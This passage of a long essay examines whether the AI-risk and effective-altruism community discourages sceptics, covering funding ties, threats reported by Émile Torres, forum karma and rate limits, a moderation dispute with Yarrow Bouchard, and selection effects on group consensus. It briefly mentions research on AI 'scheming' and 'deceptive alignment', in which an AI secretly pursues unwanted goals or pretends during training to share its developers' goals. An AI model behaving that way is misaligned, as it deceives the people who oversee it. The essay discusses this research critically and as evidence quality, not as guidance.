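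They blamed this mainly on money. Most work in EA depends on a few funders who know one another, so the authors expected that an applicant who got a reputation for heretical views might never get a grant from any of them. They believed the funders who said they valued different opinions, but still thought silence was the only safe strategy for most people. They also repeated Cremer and Kemp's story, adding that the dispute had caused serious conflict inside Kemp's centre for much of 2021.

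The critics' best example is about cryptocurrency, not AI. When the effective altruism (EA) movement held a contest for criticism of itself, a member entered under a pseudonym and warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing. In November 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed, and EA lost one of its largest funders. Judges can miss a good essay without suppressing it, but the entrant had a warning the movement badly needed and feared that signing it would damage their career.

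A reader asked for one concrete example of a good deep critique that EA had not properly considered. Another commenter, a researcher, called the post's reasoning circular because it was published under a pseudonym and then cited itself as proof that critics need pseudonyms. He thought EA was unusually open to criticism. He said Leopold Aschenbrenner had been richly rewarded, when very young, for criticising EA's views on economic growth. He added that forum readers had welcomed a recent post that used interest rates to argue against short AI timelines, though he had never heard of its authors.

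"Doing EA Better" answered that there are few examples of suppressed critiques because frightened people don't publish. That may be true, but if a lack of examples counts as evidence of suppression, nothing could count against the claim. This is the same mistake as dismissing every clean safety test. An anonymous survey like the one Alexander had suggested to Taylor would be better evidence.

Some readers also suspected that "deep" meant left-wing, and that the authors would be less keen for EA to learn from its conservative critics. Others compared EA with other groups, and one who had worked in charities and academia found that people there became prickly much faster than people in EA.

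The interest-rate post is the example closest to the extinction premises, and it suggests that how risky it was to dissent depended on the target. Its unknown authors attacked the community's forecasts, and readers applauded. The people who wanted anonymity were mostly criticising leaders, funders or the distribution of power. These cases are too few to be confident of the pattern, but it would make sense, because a sceptical forecast doesn't threaten anybody's job unless many people believe it.

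### Émile Torres and the threats

Émile Torres publicly turned against longtermism in late 2019. In the 2023 Truthdig article *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres describes receiving an anonymous message in October 2022 which warned that "an EA superhero will break your kneecaps". A second account repeated the threat the next day and later wished that Torres had never been born. In November, an anonymous email told Torres to get psychiatric help "before it's too late, buddy", and another account threatened to publish private information.

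Torres saw the messages first-hand, but the senders were anonymous, and Torres infers from what they wrote that they belonged to the movement. That is plausible for at least some of the senders, but it doesn't show that anyone in a position of responsibility approved. Torres also quotes Simon Knutsson, another critic of longtermism, who wrote in 2019 that he had become concerned for his own safety. He worried most about someone who thought a vast, happy future mattered enormously and saw him as an obstacle to it.

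People in the community complain that Torres often exaggerates. The former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had looked for punished critics discussed an earlier article by Torres, who claimed to have spent months collecting reports of censorship for it. The only specific incident in its section on cancellation was a moderator's deletion of a Facebook post in 2013. According to the former employee, Torres left out that the moderator now saw the deletion as a mistake, and that the staff member who had phoned the post's author was a friend who wanted to talk about the ideas in the post.

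The Truthdig article shows the same tendency. Someone had asked Yudkowsky how many people were "allowed to die" to prevent powerful AI, and he answered that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population. Torres concludes from this that Yudkowsky thinks more than eight billion people should be allowed to die. Yudkowsky's answer is alarming, but he was describing the worst outcome he would still prefer to extinction, not proposing it. This doesn't make Torres's account of the threats less credible, since someone can exaggerate an opponent's views and still report threats accurately. But the exaggeration helps explain why many members stopped engaging with Torres, and it makes Torres's experience a poor guide to what would happen to a quieter sceptic.

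Torres may also have affected how people treated Cremer and Kemp. A commenter later said that some of the criticism of their paper was due to Torres's involvement as a co-author, although the published version names only Cremer and Kemp. If that is right, some reviewers were reacting to their distrust of Torres as well as to the paper's argument.

### Too gloomy for the community

Some people make the opposite complaint, that the community silences those who are most afraid. In *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, funnyfranco (2025) says that AI safety researchers can call alignment hard, call timelines short and even doubt that humanity will survive, but cannot say that it is already too late. According to the essay, anyone who does is treated as a "defeatist" or a crank, because salaries and grants depend on the hope that the work can succeed.

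The writer is outside the community and admits having no funding, job or invitations to lose, so the essay is not first-hand evidence about pressure on researchers. It was unpopular with forum readers, but they could have had other reasons. For example, it calls extinction inevitable and then appeals for quick action to prevent it. The community has not shut out Yudkowsky, even though his p(doom) is above 95%.

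Still, the suspicion about incentives is reasonable. A safety organisation would find it hard to raise money by announcing either that safety research is useless or that AI is safe. Yudkowsky thinks governments could still stop AI development, so his view leaves something to be done. If donors and employers prefer people who think the danger is both serious and preventable, they would mildly discourage both extremes. Critics usually describe instead a community in which more alarm always brings more approval. The writer also reports being told by strangers outside the community to commit suicide for these views, so Torres was not the only person abused for writing about the subject.

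### How dissent becomes costly without a censor

Most of these accounts make sense without assuming that anyone acted in bad faith. When somebody in the AI-risk community falls out with their boss, their friends, the people they live with and competing employers may all know the boss. That can make it harder to complain, change jobs or get away from the argument than it would be in an ordinary profession.

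A 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues describes four kinds of activity that sustain such a community. Online forums and careers advice bring people in and let them talk to each other. Members use forecasts to judge how urgent the problem is. Research papers, many of them shared on the same forums, turn the concern into technical questions, and prize competitions pay people to answer questions that funders have chosen. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the forums. Nobody has to force the student to agree, but by the end the student would have few well-informed friends who disagree.

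Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team began the work in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was pouring into an already close-knit group. Some computer science professors took grants that freed them from teaching, without asking what the donor believed. Ahmed also kept meeting people, some in EA-branded clothing, who said they disagreed with some of the ideas but really liked the community. They evidently felt able to tell a stranger that they disagreed, but they also had friends to lose and could easily decide that a particular disagreement wasn't worth the trouble.

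The study shows how ideas and people circulate, but doesn't measure what happens to those who dissent. It deliberately leaves out a detailed comparison with other communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, research on AI ethics. It also appeared in a journal issue of critical papers whose authors, Torres among them, reviewed one another's work. The editors told Hendrix they had wanted a "supportive" process because reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative about the computing community. Like AI safety researchers before them, these critics had met resistance from the usual gatekeepers and formed a small circle of their own. In work presented at a 2026 conference, researchers mapped co-authorship in AI ethics and AI safety and found both fields densely insular, with about 83% of links joining people in the same field.

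Transformer describes the ties in more detail. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It and a small circle of like-minded donors also support the main programmes that train new safety researchers. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and other staff came from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Transformer says it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at an AI company. Some live and date only within the community. Transformer warns that people in such a bubble can mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so at least one organisation that depends on this money has published criticism of the arrangement.

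When these ties overlap, one disagreement can affect several parts of a person's life. A junior researcher on a one-year grant might come to think that the risk of extinction is about 1% and that the field should shrink. Publishing that argument would benefit everyone who reads it, but any damage would fall on the researcher. A housemate may work for an organisation that would lose money, and the housemate's friend may assess the researcher's next grant application. They might all behave well, but the researcher can't be sure of that in advance and can avoid the risk by writing about something else.

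The problem is worse when the same people produce the evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examined research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. It compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which hopeful researchers saw more in the animals' signs than was there. It warned of "groupthink" in the AI work, because most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in one tight-knit community who already expected very powerful AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously.

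Sceptical outsiders can correct that kind of bias by repeating experiments, but there may be few of them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten openly discussed their limitations. With so small a sample, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. If the result holds up, these researchers readily admit uncertainty but seldom get someone who disagrees with them to check their work. That wouldn't prove that anyone kept other researchers out, since they may not have wanted to do the checking.

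### Small fields are close-knit

Defenders of the community say that most of this is normal. Any small field has few employers and few experts, and they all know one another. Academics marry each other so often that they call the difficulty of finding two jobs in the same place the "two-body problem". Familiarity also saves time, which matters especially to people who expect superintelligence within a few years. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet.

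They also had little choice at first. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics regarded work on extinction risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young researcher who worried about AI in 2012 could expect little help from a university department, so the community had to supply its own money, training and readers. So for much of the community's history, believers rather than doubters were at a disadvantage in the wider academic world.

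This defence explains how the community became insular and makes it unlikely that anyone designed it to keep doubters out, but it doesn't make dissent any easier for the people inside. Krueger has also listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in mainstream venues. Some say they don't know how to write that sort of paper or are too busy, which newcomers to a neglected subject might well say. Another reason is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, and people who feel that way are unlikely to seek out strangers who disagree with them.

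The original excuse is also weaker than it was. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to one leading training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. Governments also employ safety researchers. Summerfield and colleagues criticised the evidence for scheming while working for the British government. Someone whose next grant depended on a donor worried about AI would have had more reason to hesitate.

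Inside the AI companies, researchers can instead face pressure not to publish about AI's downsides. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Another former employee described policy, legal and communications staff combing through papers for anything unflattering, so researchers avoided projects they might not be allowed to publish. A safety researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a company may therefore find it harder to publish bad news about AI and easier to publish good news.

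## How do the forums treat sceptical posts?

Much of the AI-risk community argues on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where people can post doubts without a grant, a publisher or an employer's permission. But readers vote on everything there, and their votes affect how many people see a post and how often its author can post again. If members punish disbelief, an outsider should be able to find signs of it in the votes.

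### Karma and rate limits

The net total of votes on a post or comment is its karma, and a writer's karma is the total for everything they have written. Posts with high karma are easier to find. According to *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, members' votes are weighted by their karma, and anyone can cast a "strong vote" when they care a lot. Weighting votes by karma helps keep out spam, but it also gives extra weight to established members' beliefs.

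Low karma limits how much a person can write. LessWrong introduced automatic rate limits in 2023, and the EA Forum then adopted the same ones, partly because new users were posting a lot of poor AI-generated text. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023) gives the thresholds as they stood in January 2025. These are the ones most likely to affect a sceptic:

| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | Three comments a day, two posts a week |
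| Total karma below zero | One comment a day, one post a fortnight |
| −5 over the last 20 posts and comments, with at least four downvoters | One comment a day |
| −15 on a single post, with at least four downvoters | One post a week |

The moderators require several downvoters so that one angry reader can't silence somebody. In the discussion of *Rate limiting as a mod tool*, a member had worried that anyone could search for people with low recent scores and shut them out with a few strong votes. A moderator later admitted that the safeguard wasn't good enough. Someone who comments a lot will probably have annoyed four people in their last 20 comments, and then a single strong vote can push them over the threshold.

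A colleague of the same moderator thought the limits affected very few people. One user disagreed, in a reply that the limits had delayed by seven days. The colleague conceded that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed "quite bad".

### What newcomers have to know

LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. They expect the writer to know what others have already argued on the subject, much of it in the Sequences, which originally ran to about 700 posts and are also available as a selection of 50. They set a particularly high standard for anything about AI, because so many newcomers want to write about it. In 2023 one moderator estimated that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users were good enough.

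Newcomers may question common positions on LessWrong as long as they respond to the existing arguments. That is fair, but it makes more work for sceptics. A newcomer who accepts the extinction premises can build on them in a paragraph, while one who rejects them has to find the standard defences and answer each one. The moderators who judge those answers are also not neutral, since the people who run LessWrong are, according to the guide, mostly motivated by wanting powerful AI to turn out well. They do publish rejected submissions, with names removed, so that anyone can check their decisions.

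The Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research on AI safety, is more selective. It has had several hundred contributors since its launch in 2018, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!* Anyone else can submit a post, which moderators accept or reject within three days, according to the forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime and stays there even if the moderators reject it.

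In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher complained that the forum had refused them membership after a long and opaque process. The researcher had co-written summaries of 70 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, but could not reply to comments on them because only members could comment. The forum's team replied under the post that it invited almost nobody without a long record of alignment work that the team considered good. The researcher wasn't a sceptic, so the case shows only that the standard was strict and unclear to outsiders. But someone who thinks alignment research is unnecessary is unlikely to build up such a record.

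### How honest votes can bury a post

Members can vote a sceptical post well below zero without coordinating. Suppose 100 people read one, of whom 80 accept the extinction premises and 20 doubt them. If a quarter of each group votes according to whether they agree, and nobody else votes, the post gets 20 downvotes and five upvotes, for a score of −15. If half of the downvoters have votes worth three points each, the downvotes total 40 points (10 × 3 + 10 × 1) and the score is −35.

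Three-quarters of the readers did nothing, and the rest gave an honest opinion. But under its thresholds, LessWrong limits the author to one post a week even for the milder result.

A good score doesn't rule this effect out. If votes count equally again and another 30 readers vote up any well-argued post, whatever its conclusion, the sceptical post scores 15, which looks like a decent reception. But an equally good post *defending* the premises would get 20 votes up and five down from the people who vote by agreement, plus the same 30, and would score 45. Its author would gain three times as much karma for work of the same quality, and the sceptic would have no way of knowing.

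In June 2022 LessWrong tried to fix this by adding a separate agreement vote to comments. Reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting*, proposed that the EA Forum copy it, so that readers could value a contribution without endorsing its claim. He also passed on LessWrong users' complaints that the two scales were confusing to look at and tiring to use. The EA Forum soon adopted the idea for its comment threads. Agreement votes don't change anyone's karma or the order of comments. If the imaginary post had been a comment, the 25 people who vote by agreement could have used the second scale instead, giving the comment an agreement score of −15 and leaving its karma at 30.

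A separate vote for agreement protects sceptics only partly. On LessWrong it covers comments but not full-length posts, though the guide asks readers to vote on posts in the same spirit. Nor can anyone make readers separate whether they agree with a comment from whether they would recommend it. One LessWrong member said that, other things being equal, they *wanted* to recommend a comment more if they agreed with it. It's hard to call this unreasonable, since a claim you think is false is usually less useful to other people. A reader who finds a conclusion absurd will also tend to think the argument for it is bad.

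### "Just because I disagree"

*Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* addresses the complaint that readers downvote people merely for disagreeing. The moderator who wrote it accepted that this sometimes happens, but thought it was seldom the main reason. In the moderator's view, most of the people who complained had argued badly or had repeated old points without answering the standard replies.

The moderator then divided posts into four kinds. Good posts that agree with the consensus usually do well, and good contrarian posts often do even better. Bad contrarian posts usually lose karma, but bad posts that agree with the consensus tend to gain a little, or a lot if they are funny or moving.

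If this is accurate, voting penalises mediocre sceptics but not excellent ones, and most people's first few posts are mediocre. A mediocre believer picks up a few points and keeps writing, while a sceptic of the same ability goes below zero, runs into a rate limit and perhaps gives up. After some years the site would have many practised believers and few practised sceptics, even though its readers sincerely enjoy a good critique. The moderator was giving an impression from looking at votes, not a measurement, but had no motive to invent the part that is unflattering to LessWrong.

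### The deleted post of 2010

The best-known case of suppressed discussion on LessWrong involved a ban, not votes. In July 2010 a member called Roko posted a thought experiment, later known as "Roko's basilisk", in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Yudkowsky rebuked him furiously, deleted the post, and banned discussion of the idea on the site for about five years, which made the idea famous. He later said that he hadn't thought the argument was right, but that it was irresponsible to spread an idea that would only hurt its readers if some version of it did work.

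Critics often cite Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's idea, and it does show that LessWrong's founder was prepared to close a subject on his own authority. But Roko was not a sceptic. His idea assumes superintelligence, and banning it did not protect the extinction premises from doubt. If anything, Yudkowsky was trying to keep readers from taking the idea too seriously.

### Yarrow Bouchard's complaint

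The most detailed recent complaint comes from Yarrow Bouchard, who has followed EA since before it had a name and once helped to run a university group. In *Yarrow's Quick takes* (Bouchard, 2023), a thread of short posts, she wrote in April 2025 that her heart was no longer in the movement. She thought talk of human-level AI and the culture of LessWrong had taken it over. In June she left the EA Forum indefinitely because taking part was "just too unpleasant". A few people had been nasty to her, and she found herself memorising their names to avoid their replies. By October she was posting again.

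In December 2025 she complained about the rate limits. She had over 1,000 karma and a positive score on all 24 of her posts, but she was limited to one comment a day because of a few unpopular comments under a post about MIRI. The restriction would last until she had earned 25 karma from new comments, which the daily limit made slow. She could have lifted it by deleting an unpopular comment, but she refused. She also wrote that the limits made her reluctant to criticise certain organisations and books, the effect that critics of the community worry about most.

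She gave examples of her comments that had lost karma although she was right. One corrected the misuse of a machine-learning term. Another pointed out an error in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which later accepted the correction and revised its report. These examples are useful because they don't depend on who is right about AI doom, though she chose them herself. Her full-length post about a flaw in one of the institute's surveys scored 39, so readers as a whole weren't hostile to the subject.

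A forum member called Jason agreed with her about the procedure. He called the restriction a "soft suspension", imposed by a handful of anonymous voters in one thread, some of whom might have been her opponents in the argument. None of them had to give a reason, and they may not have realised they were suspending anybody. For established users, he wanted low karma to trigger only a moderator review. That seems a clear improvement, and it would add little work for moderators, since established users should rarely reach the threshold.

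Thomas Kwa, another member, was less sympathetic. He averaged about ten karma per post or comment to Bouchard's 2.3, though he allowed that his opinions might be more popular. After skimming the comments she had linked to, he thought readers often objected to her reasoning, not only her conclusions. He advised her to use friendlier phrasing and make clear that she didn't hold the other views people associate with hostile critics. He added that he was describing how communities behave, not defending it. Bouchard answered that people who downvote whatever looks like bad reasoning will, on average, downvote what they disagree with.

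But she also reported that three of the about five people she had argued with at length in the previous two months had changed their minds in some significant way. That is rare on the internet, and it doesn't sound like a community that treats extinction as an axiom.

The dispute escalated in January 2026, when the moderators themselves limited her to two comments a week with no end date. She said publicly that she had only partly understood their explanation, and took it to mean that they wanted less debate and criticism. A moderator replied that the problem was the way she disagreed. He cited repeated snarky comments, overly literal readings of other people, and long arguments that wore down the people she argued with. He recalled that in one week she had written almost a fifth of all the words on the forum. He also said he had told her that critical voices like hers were crucial.

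Bouchard answered that she had asked for examples of snark and he had said he didn't have time. By her count he had sent three private messages of 971 words in total, and the reasons had changed between the first and the last. She first heard in the public exchange that she wrote too much. She also said that others had mocked her and called her stupid while she stayed polite.

Other members were divided. One who disagreed with her about AI thought that a ban was unjustified and that some of the people she argued with had behaved worse. Another, who had little time and found that long, combative comments put them off joining in, thanked the moderators. The moderator had complained of misunderstandings that were "difficult to dispel", and a third member pointed out that moderators will see more of those in arguments they already reject.

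A forum can reasonably restrain someone who writes a fifth of its content, whatever their opinions. But when moderators also judge whether that person has misunderstood, they are partly judging the argument. The moderator admitted that it was unfair for Bouchard to have to explain the decision herself, and said he would discuss announcing such decisions publicly again. Without published examples, outsiders can't tell whether an equally prolific and prickly believer would have received the same treatment.

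### Was she voted down for being wrong?

Bouchard's testimony about the forum is separate from her opinions about AI, which have held up poorly. In May 2025 she wrote that language models had "extremely limited capabilities" and were improving slowly. Two months later, AI achieved a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad. She has also put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at much less than 0.01%, a bold estimate at the time that is now close to indefensible. Her forecast that AI investment is a bubble that will burst is unresolved, and she has offered to bet $20 for charity on it.

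Some readers may therefore have voted her down because they correctly thought she was wrong, so her low scores can't simply be put down to prejudice. The votes can still do harm, because voters in 2025 couldn't know how 2026 would turn out, and a forum that silences people it thinks are wrong will also silence some who are right.

Of Bouchard's 20 most recent posts, from October 2025 to October 2026, 19 have positive scores. The median is 14.5. The highest score, 56, went to an argument that self-driving cars are far from solved, and the only negative score, −7, went to a piece called "EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0". A short post that disputed a popular claim among LessWrong members that the site spotted covid-19 before everyone else scored 18. One reader strongly upvoted it while saying that they didn't quite trust her to be unbiased.

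These figures are compatible with a penalty for scepticism like the one in the worked example, where a good post scores 15 instead of 45, but not with the claim that readers bury every sceptical post. Her trouble was mostly with comments, where she was arguing with particular people.

### Critics who did well

Some critics have had a much better reception than that. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long case on LessWrong against donating to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued, among other things, that people could build AI as a tool that answers questions and has no goals of its own, and that the institute had neglected this possibility. He was disputing premise 2 and criticising Yudkowsky's institute on Yudkowsky's own website. According to *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, his post was for a long time the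 most upvoted on the site.

In "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case", from October 2022, Katja Grace looked for gaps in the standard argument. She suggested that useful AIs might not pursue goals as relentlessly as the argument requires, that an AI's values could differ a little from human ones without disaster, and that intelligence alone might not bring overwhelming power. These points directly challenge premises 2, 3 and 4, and readers received them warmly. Trötzmüller's interviews with sceptics scored 293 that year, and Sempere's post about pressure on newcomers also scored in the hundreds.

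The movement has paid for criticism too. In 2022 its organisers offered more than $100,000 in prizes for the best critiques of EA. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin's review of a well-known model for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. The unsuccessful warning about cryptocurrency money was entered in the same contest. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest on AI risk and gave prizes to several essays which argued that the danger was smaller or further away than its own staff believed. One argued that "deceptive alignment", in which an AI pretends during training to share its developers' goals, was less than 1% likely by default.

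It would be strange for people who held the extinction premises as an axiom to pay strangers to attack them. Karnofsky, Grace and Trötzmüller won over ordinary readers, which matters because a sceptic could dismiss a contest as weak evidence of how the forum usually treats sceptical posts, since its judges have promised to be open-minded.

### Do welcome critics already half agree?

Most of the critics whose posts were best received share much of the worry about AI. Grace has spent years studying the risk from AI, and neither Trötzmüller nor Sempere dismisses it. Karnofsky had serious doubts in 2012, but later changed his mind and directed large sums to AI safety.

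Critics who reject the danger more completely have received lower scores. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* scored 108 on the EA Forum, and Bouchard's posts mostly score between 8 and 39. These scores are still positive and the sample is very small, but the pattern is what you would expect if readers gave higher scores to critics who accept more of the argument.

A more innocent explanation is that people who take the risk seriously may write better critiques, or at least critiques better suited to the audience. They have usually read more about the subject, know which objections already have good answers, use the vocabulary that readers expect, and have friends and a reputation on the site. Someone who thinks the subject is silly will seldom spend months on it, and will probably write for a magazine instead. Both explanations predict the same scores, so we can't tell which is right by collecting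 more examples of popular critics.

### A study that could tell

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing votes on sceptical and alarmed posts of similar quality. Kwa suggested checking how often readers upvote comments they disagree with, which would be an easy first step. LessWrong and the EA Forum record karma and agreement separately for each comment, and anyone can download the figures. Kwa suspected that LessWrong's readers upvote such comments more often than the EA Forum's do. But a strong link between karma and agreement wouldn't prove unfairness, because readers should both upvote and agree with good arguments.

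To test whether voters penalise scepticism itself, researchers would need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the voters. They could ask judges to rate how well several hundred posts about AI risk are argued, with the scores and authors' names removed. Half of the judges should be sceptics and half believers, since each group will slightly favour its own side. The researchers would then compare the karma of sceptical and alarmed posts with similar ratings, allowing for how well known the authors were. If karma varies by about 30 points for unrelated reasons, they would need roughly 140 posts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point penalty. They should look most closely at mediocre posts, where the LessWrong moderator's impression implies that the penalty will be largest.

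An experiment would be more convincing. Bouchard described the basic idea when she told Kwa that his average would drop if he argued under a pseudonym, however carefully, that human-level AI was very unlikely to come soon. Writers who are popular on the forums could produce pairs of posts that match in everything except their conclusion. One post might report a mistake that makes a survey look too alarming, and the other an equally serious mistake that makes it look too reassuring. The researchers would toss a coin to decide which post in each pair to publish under a new name. They would need the moderators' consent, because readers would not know they were taking part.

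Neither study would count the posts that people decided not to write. To learn about those, the researchers would have to ask members who had stopped posting, both sceptics and believers, why they stopped.

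## How can a group become surer than its evidence allows?

When doubters stop posting, the people who stay see more agreement around them than before, and they may count it as evidence. This can happen without bullying or deception. Economists, legal scholars and members of the AI-risk community have described several ways in which honest, intelligent people can become surer as a group than they should be. These processes can strengthen a true belief as easily as a false one. Finding them in the community would therefore mean that its members' agreement is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, but it wouldn't show that AI is safe.

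### People who leave halfway

Believers in an unusual claim often notice that most people who have studied it agree with them. The economist Philip Trammell explained on his blog why this shouldn't reassure them much, and *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) brought his explanation to LessWrong. Trammell's examples were the claims that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent, and that Sikhism is true.

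Someone who meets such a claim listens to a first round of arguments. If these seem weak, they usually drop the subject. Otherwise, they put their remaining objections to a believer, hear another round, and decide again whether to go on. Trammell assumes that an argument's apparent strength to each listener is its real strength plus a random error. Some people will by chance find the early arguments stronger than they are, and those people are more likely to hear the later ones.

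Suppose 1,000 people consider the five extinction premises in order. Each premise convinces 70% of the people who hear the case for it, and the rest leave. Then 300 people leave at premise 1, 210 at premise 2, 147 at premise 3, 103 at premise 4 and 72 at premise 5, so 168 people, or 17%, accept the whole argument. They can truthfully say that most people who heard the full case were convinced, because 168 of the 240 people who reached premise 5 accepted it, even though 83% of the people who began never accepted the conclusion.

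Sceptics also look weaker individually than they do as a group. Someone who left at premise 3 has an objection that 70% of the people who heard the case for that premise don't share, and the same is true of sceptics who left at any other premise. Sempere had heard enthusiastic believers say that every newcomer has a personal reason for rejecting AI doom, so believers have to convince people individually. Trammell's model predicts this whether or not AI is dangerous, so it needn't mean that the sceptics are confused.

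An outsider can therefore learn almost nothing from the unanimity of the people who remain. If each premise were good enough to convince 95% of listeners, 77% of the thousand would stay to the end, and they would be just as unanimous as the 168. To tell the two cases apart, the outsider would have to count the people who left. In the LessWrong discussion, Charlie Steiner pointed out that real people don't take arguments in a fixed order, but sample several at once and get fed up with the subject as a whole. He thought this made little difference to the result, which seems right, since the people who get fed up still leave.

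Noosphere89 also quoted a writer called 1a3orn, who noticed that a weak early step can protect the later ones. If premise 1 convinced only 20% of listeners, 200 people would go on to premise 2 and 60 would reject it, compared with 210 in the original example. Premise 2 would have fewer critics without being any more convincing. 1a3orn compared this to email scams in which the sender claims to be from Nigeria, a claim that puts off sensible readers immediately and leaves only those likely to pay. 1a3orn wasn't alleging fraud, but thought that belief systems structured this way tend to survive whatever their members intend.

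Premise 1 probably played this role for years. Many outsiders never examined the later premises because superhuman AI sounded like science fiction. Now that progress in AI has made premise 1 much easier to accept, more people should reach the later premises, and some should reject them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu fit this prediction, since they build AI, expect it to become very capable, and argue against premises 3 and 5.

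There is direct evidence that the community selects people in this way. The student organiser at Columbia followed up only with the course members who put AI safety first, and the organisers of the February 2026 summit invited people partly because they shared certain ideas. These cases don't show how much the selection adds to the group's confidence.

To measure that, someone would have to pick people at random and keep them in the discussion until they had heard the whole case. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 came closest. It kept sceptics in discussion for eight weeks and barely changed their views, but the organisers had chosen them for being sceptical. AI Impacts once ran what it called a "casual little survey" of how the American public felt about various arguments for AI risk. One commenter was embarrassed that adding counterarguments so dramatically reversed the effect, and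 suggested following each counterargument with a reply, but admitted that this might reverse the effect again. If the last thing people read has so much influence, a quick survey can't show what they would believe after hearing the whole case.

In reply to Trammell, a LessWrong member called Raemon described holding back for a while from fully accepting the case for AI risk, because the arguments were complicated and a clever person might make a false conclusion sound convincing. Over four years Raemon read responses from critics such as Robin Hanson, and found that the critics didn't seem to understand the main points, let alone answer them. Their poor objections helped persuade Raemon. Raemon has since met better critics, some of whom suggest different things to do about the problem, but still thinks the risk is very large. Noosphere89 agreed that bad objections are some evidence for a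 claim, but thought that selection limits how much anyone can learn from comparing arguments.

Raemon's reasoning is sound if the critics tried hard and failed, but much less so if the people who could have written the best objections lost interest early.

### One side works full-time

In a related complaint, Sempere wrote in 2023 that a small but intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had spent as much time looking for arguments that it isn't. When a MIRI staff member replied, Sempere pointed out that nobody draws a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute".

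His essay included a conversation among fellow members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, one of whom drew a comparison with Christian apologetics. Far more people make a living defending Christianity than attacking it, so even a fair-minded reader will find more and better-prepared material on the Christian side. Arguments like Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence take some time to understand and longer to fault. Similarly, someone whose first reaction to AI doom is that the chance is one in a million won't spend years writing a careful refutation. Their off-the-cuff objections would probably be poor and have good answers, but might be much better after several years' work.

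The same forecaster conceded that true beliefs attract full-time defenders too. Defenders of evolution built up a large stock of answers to creationists, and they were right. The complaint therefore weakens one reason for confidence in the case for AI doom, which is the feeling of having compared the arguments and found a clear winner, but it doesn't refute the case itself.

The MIRI staff member had several answers. People have argued about AI risk for a long time, and an imbalance between the sides matters much less when everyone is looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. Critics may even have put in more total effort, though it was shallower, like the effort that goes into winning an argument at the office or writing a newspaper column. And if the danger is real, people will naturally produce more arguments for it, so having more arguments on one side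 is not in itself a reason to distrust them.

A numerical example illustrates the point about the thousandth argument. Suppose each side has 100 good arguments to find, and one person working for a year finds a tenth of those their side is still missing. If believers have put in 20 years of work and sceptics five, they will have found about 88 and 41 arguments, and a reader will see a lead of more than two to one where none exists. If believers have put in 100 years and sceptics 25, the totals are about 100 and 93, so the lead has almost gone even though believers have still done four times as much work.

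So the reply works if the stock of arguments is fixed and people have nearly exhausted it. That may be true of abstract questions, such as whether intelligence and goals are independent. It is less likely for questions about real AIs, because each new generation of models gives people something new to argue about, and whoever has the most staff will get to it first.

The staff member also denied that MIRI exists to make people pessimistic, pointing out that it began by trying to speed AI up. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, backed it as a group of technological optimists and stopped within a few years, when he concluded that it was too gloomy. This is good evidence that money didn't create MIRI's pessimism. But it isn't evidence against Sempere's complaint that people who had sincerely reached a conclusion then went on finding reasons for it professionally.

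Outsiders can see the imbalance in who employs whom. It plausibly affects what members believe, but no one has measured the effect. Some people have tried to reduce the imbalance, as Open Philanthropy did with its 2023 contest. The AI industry also now has many articulate employees with a motive to argue that the danger is small.

Selection effects should matter most where nobody can test an argument independently. *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects*, a comment on the EA Forum, says this about the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and claims about what future AIs will be able to do. The commenter worries that people in EA don't appreciate how qualitative these arguments are, and how dangerous that is when combined with selection. Readers can check a measurement or a proof whatever its author's motives, but they mostly judge a qualitative argument by whether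 they can think of a good objection, which depends partly on whether anybody has been paid to look for one.

### Copying and double counting

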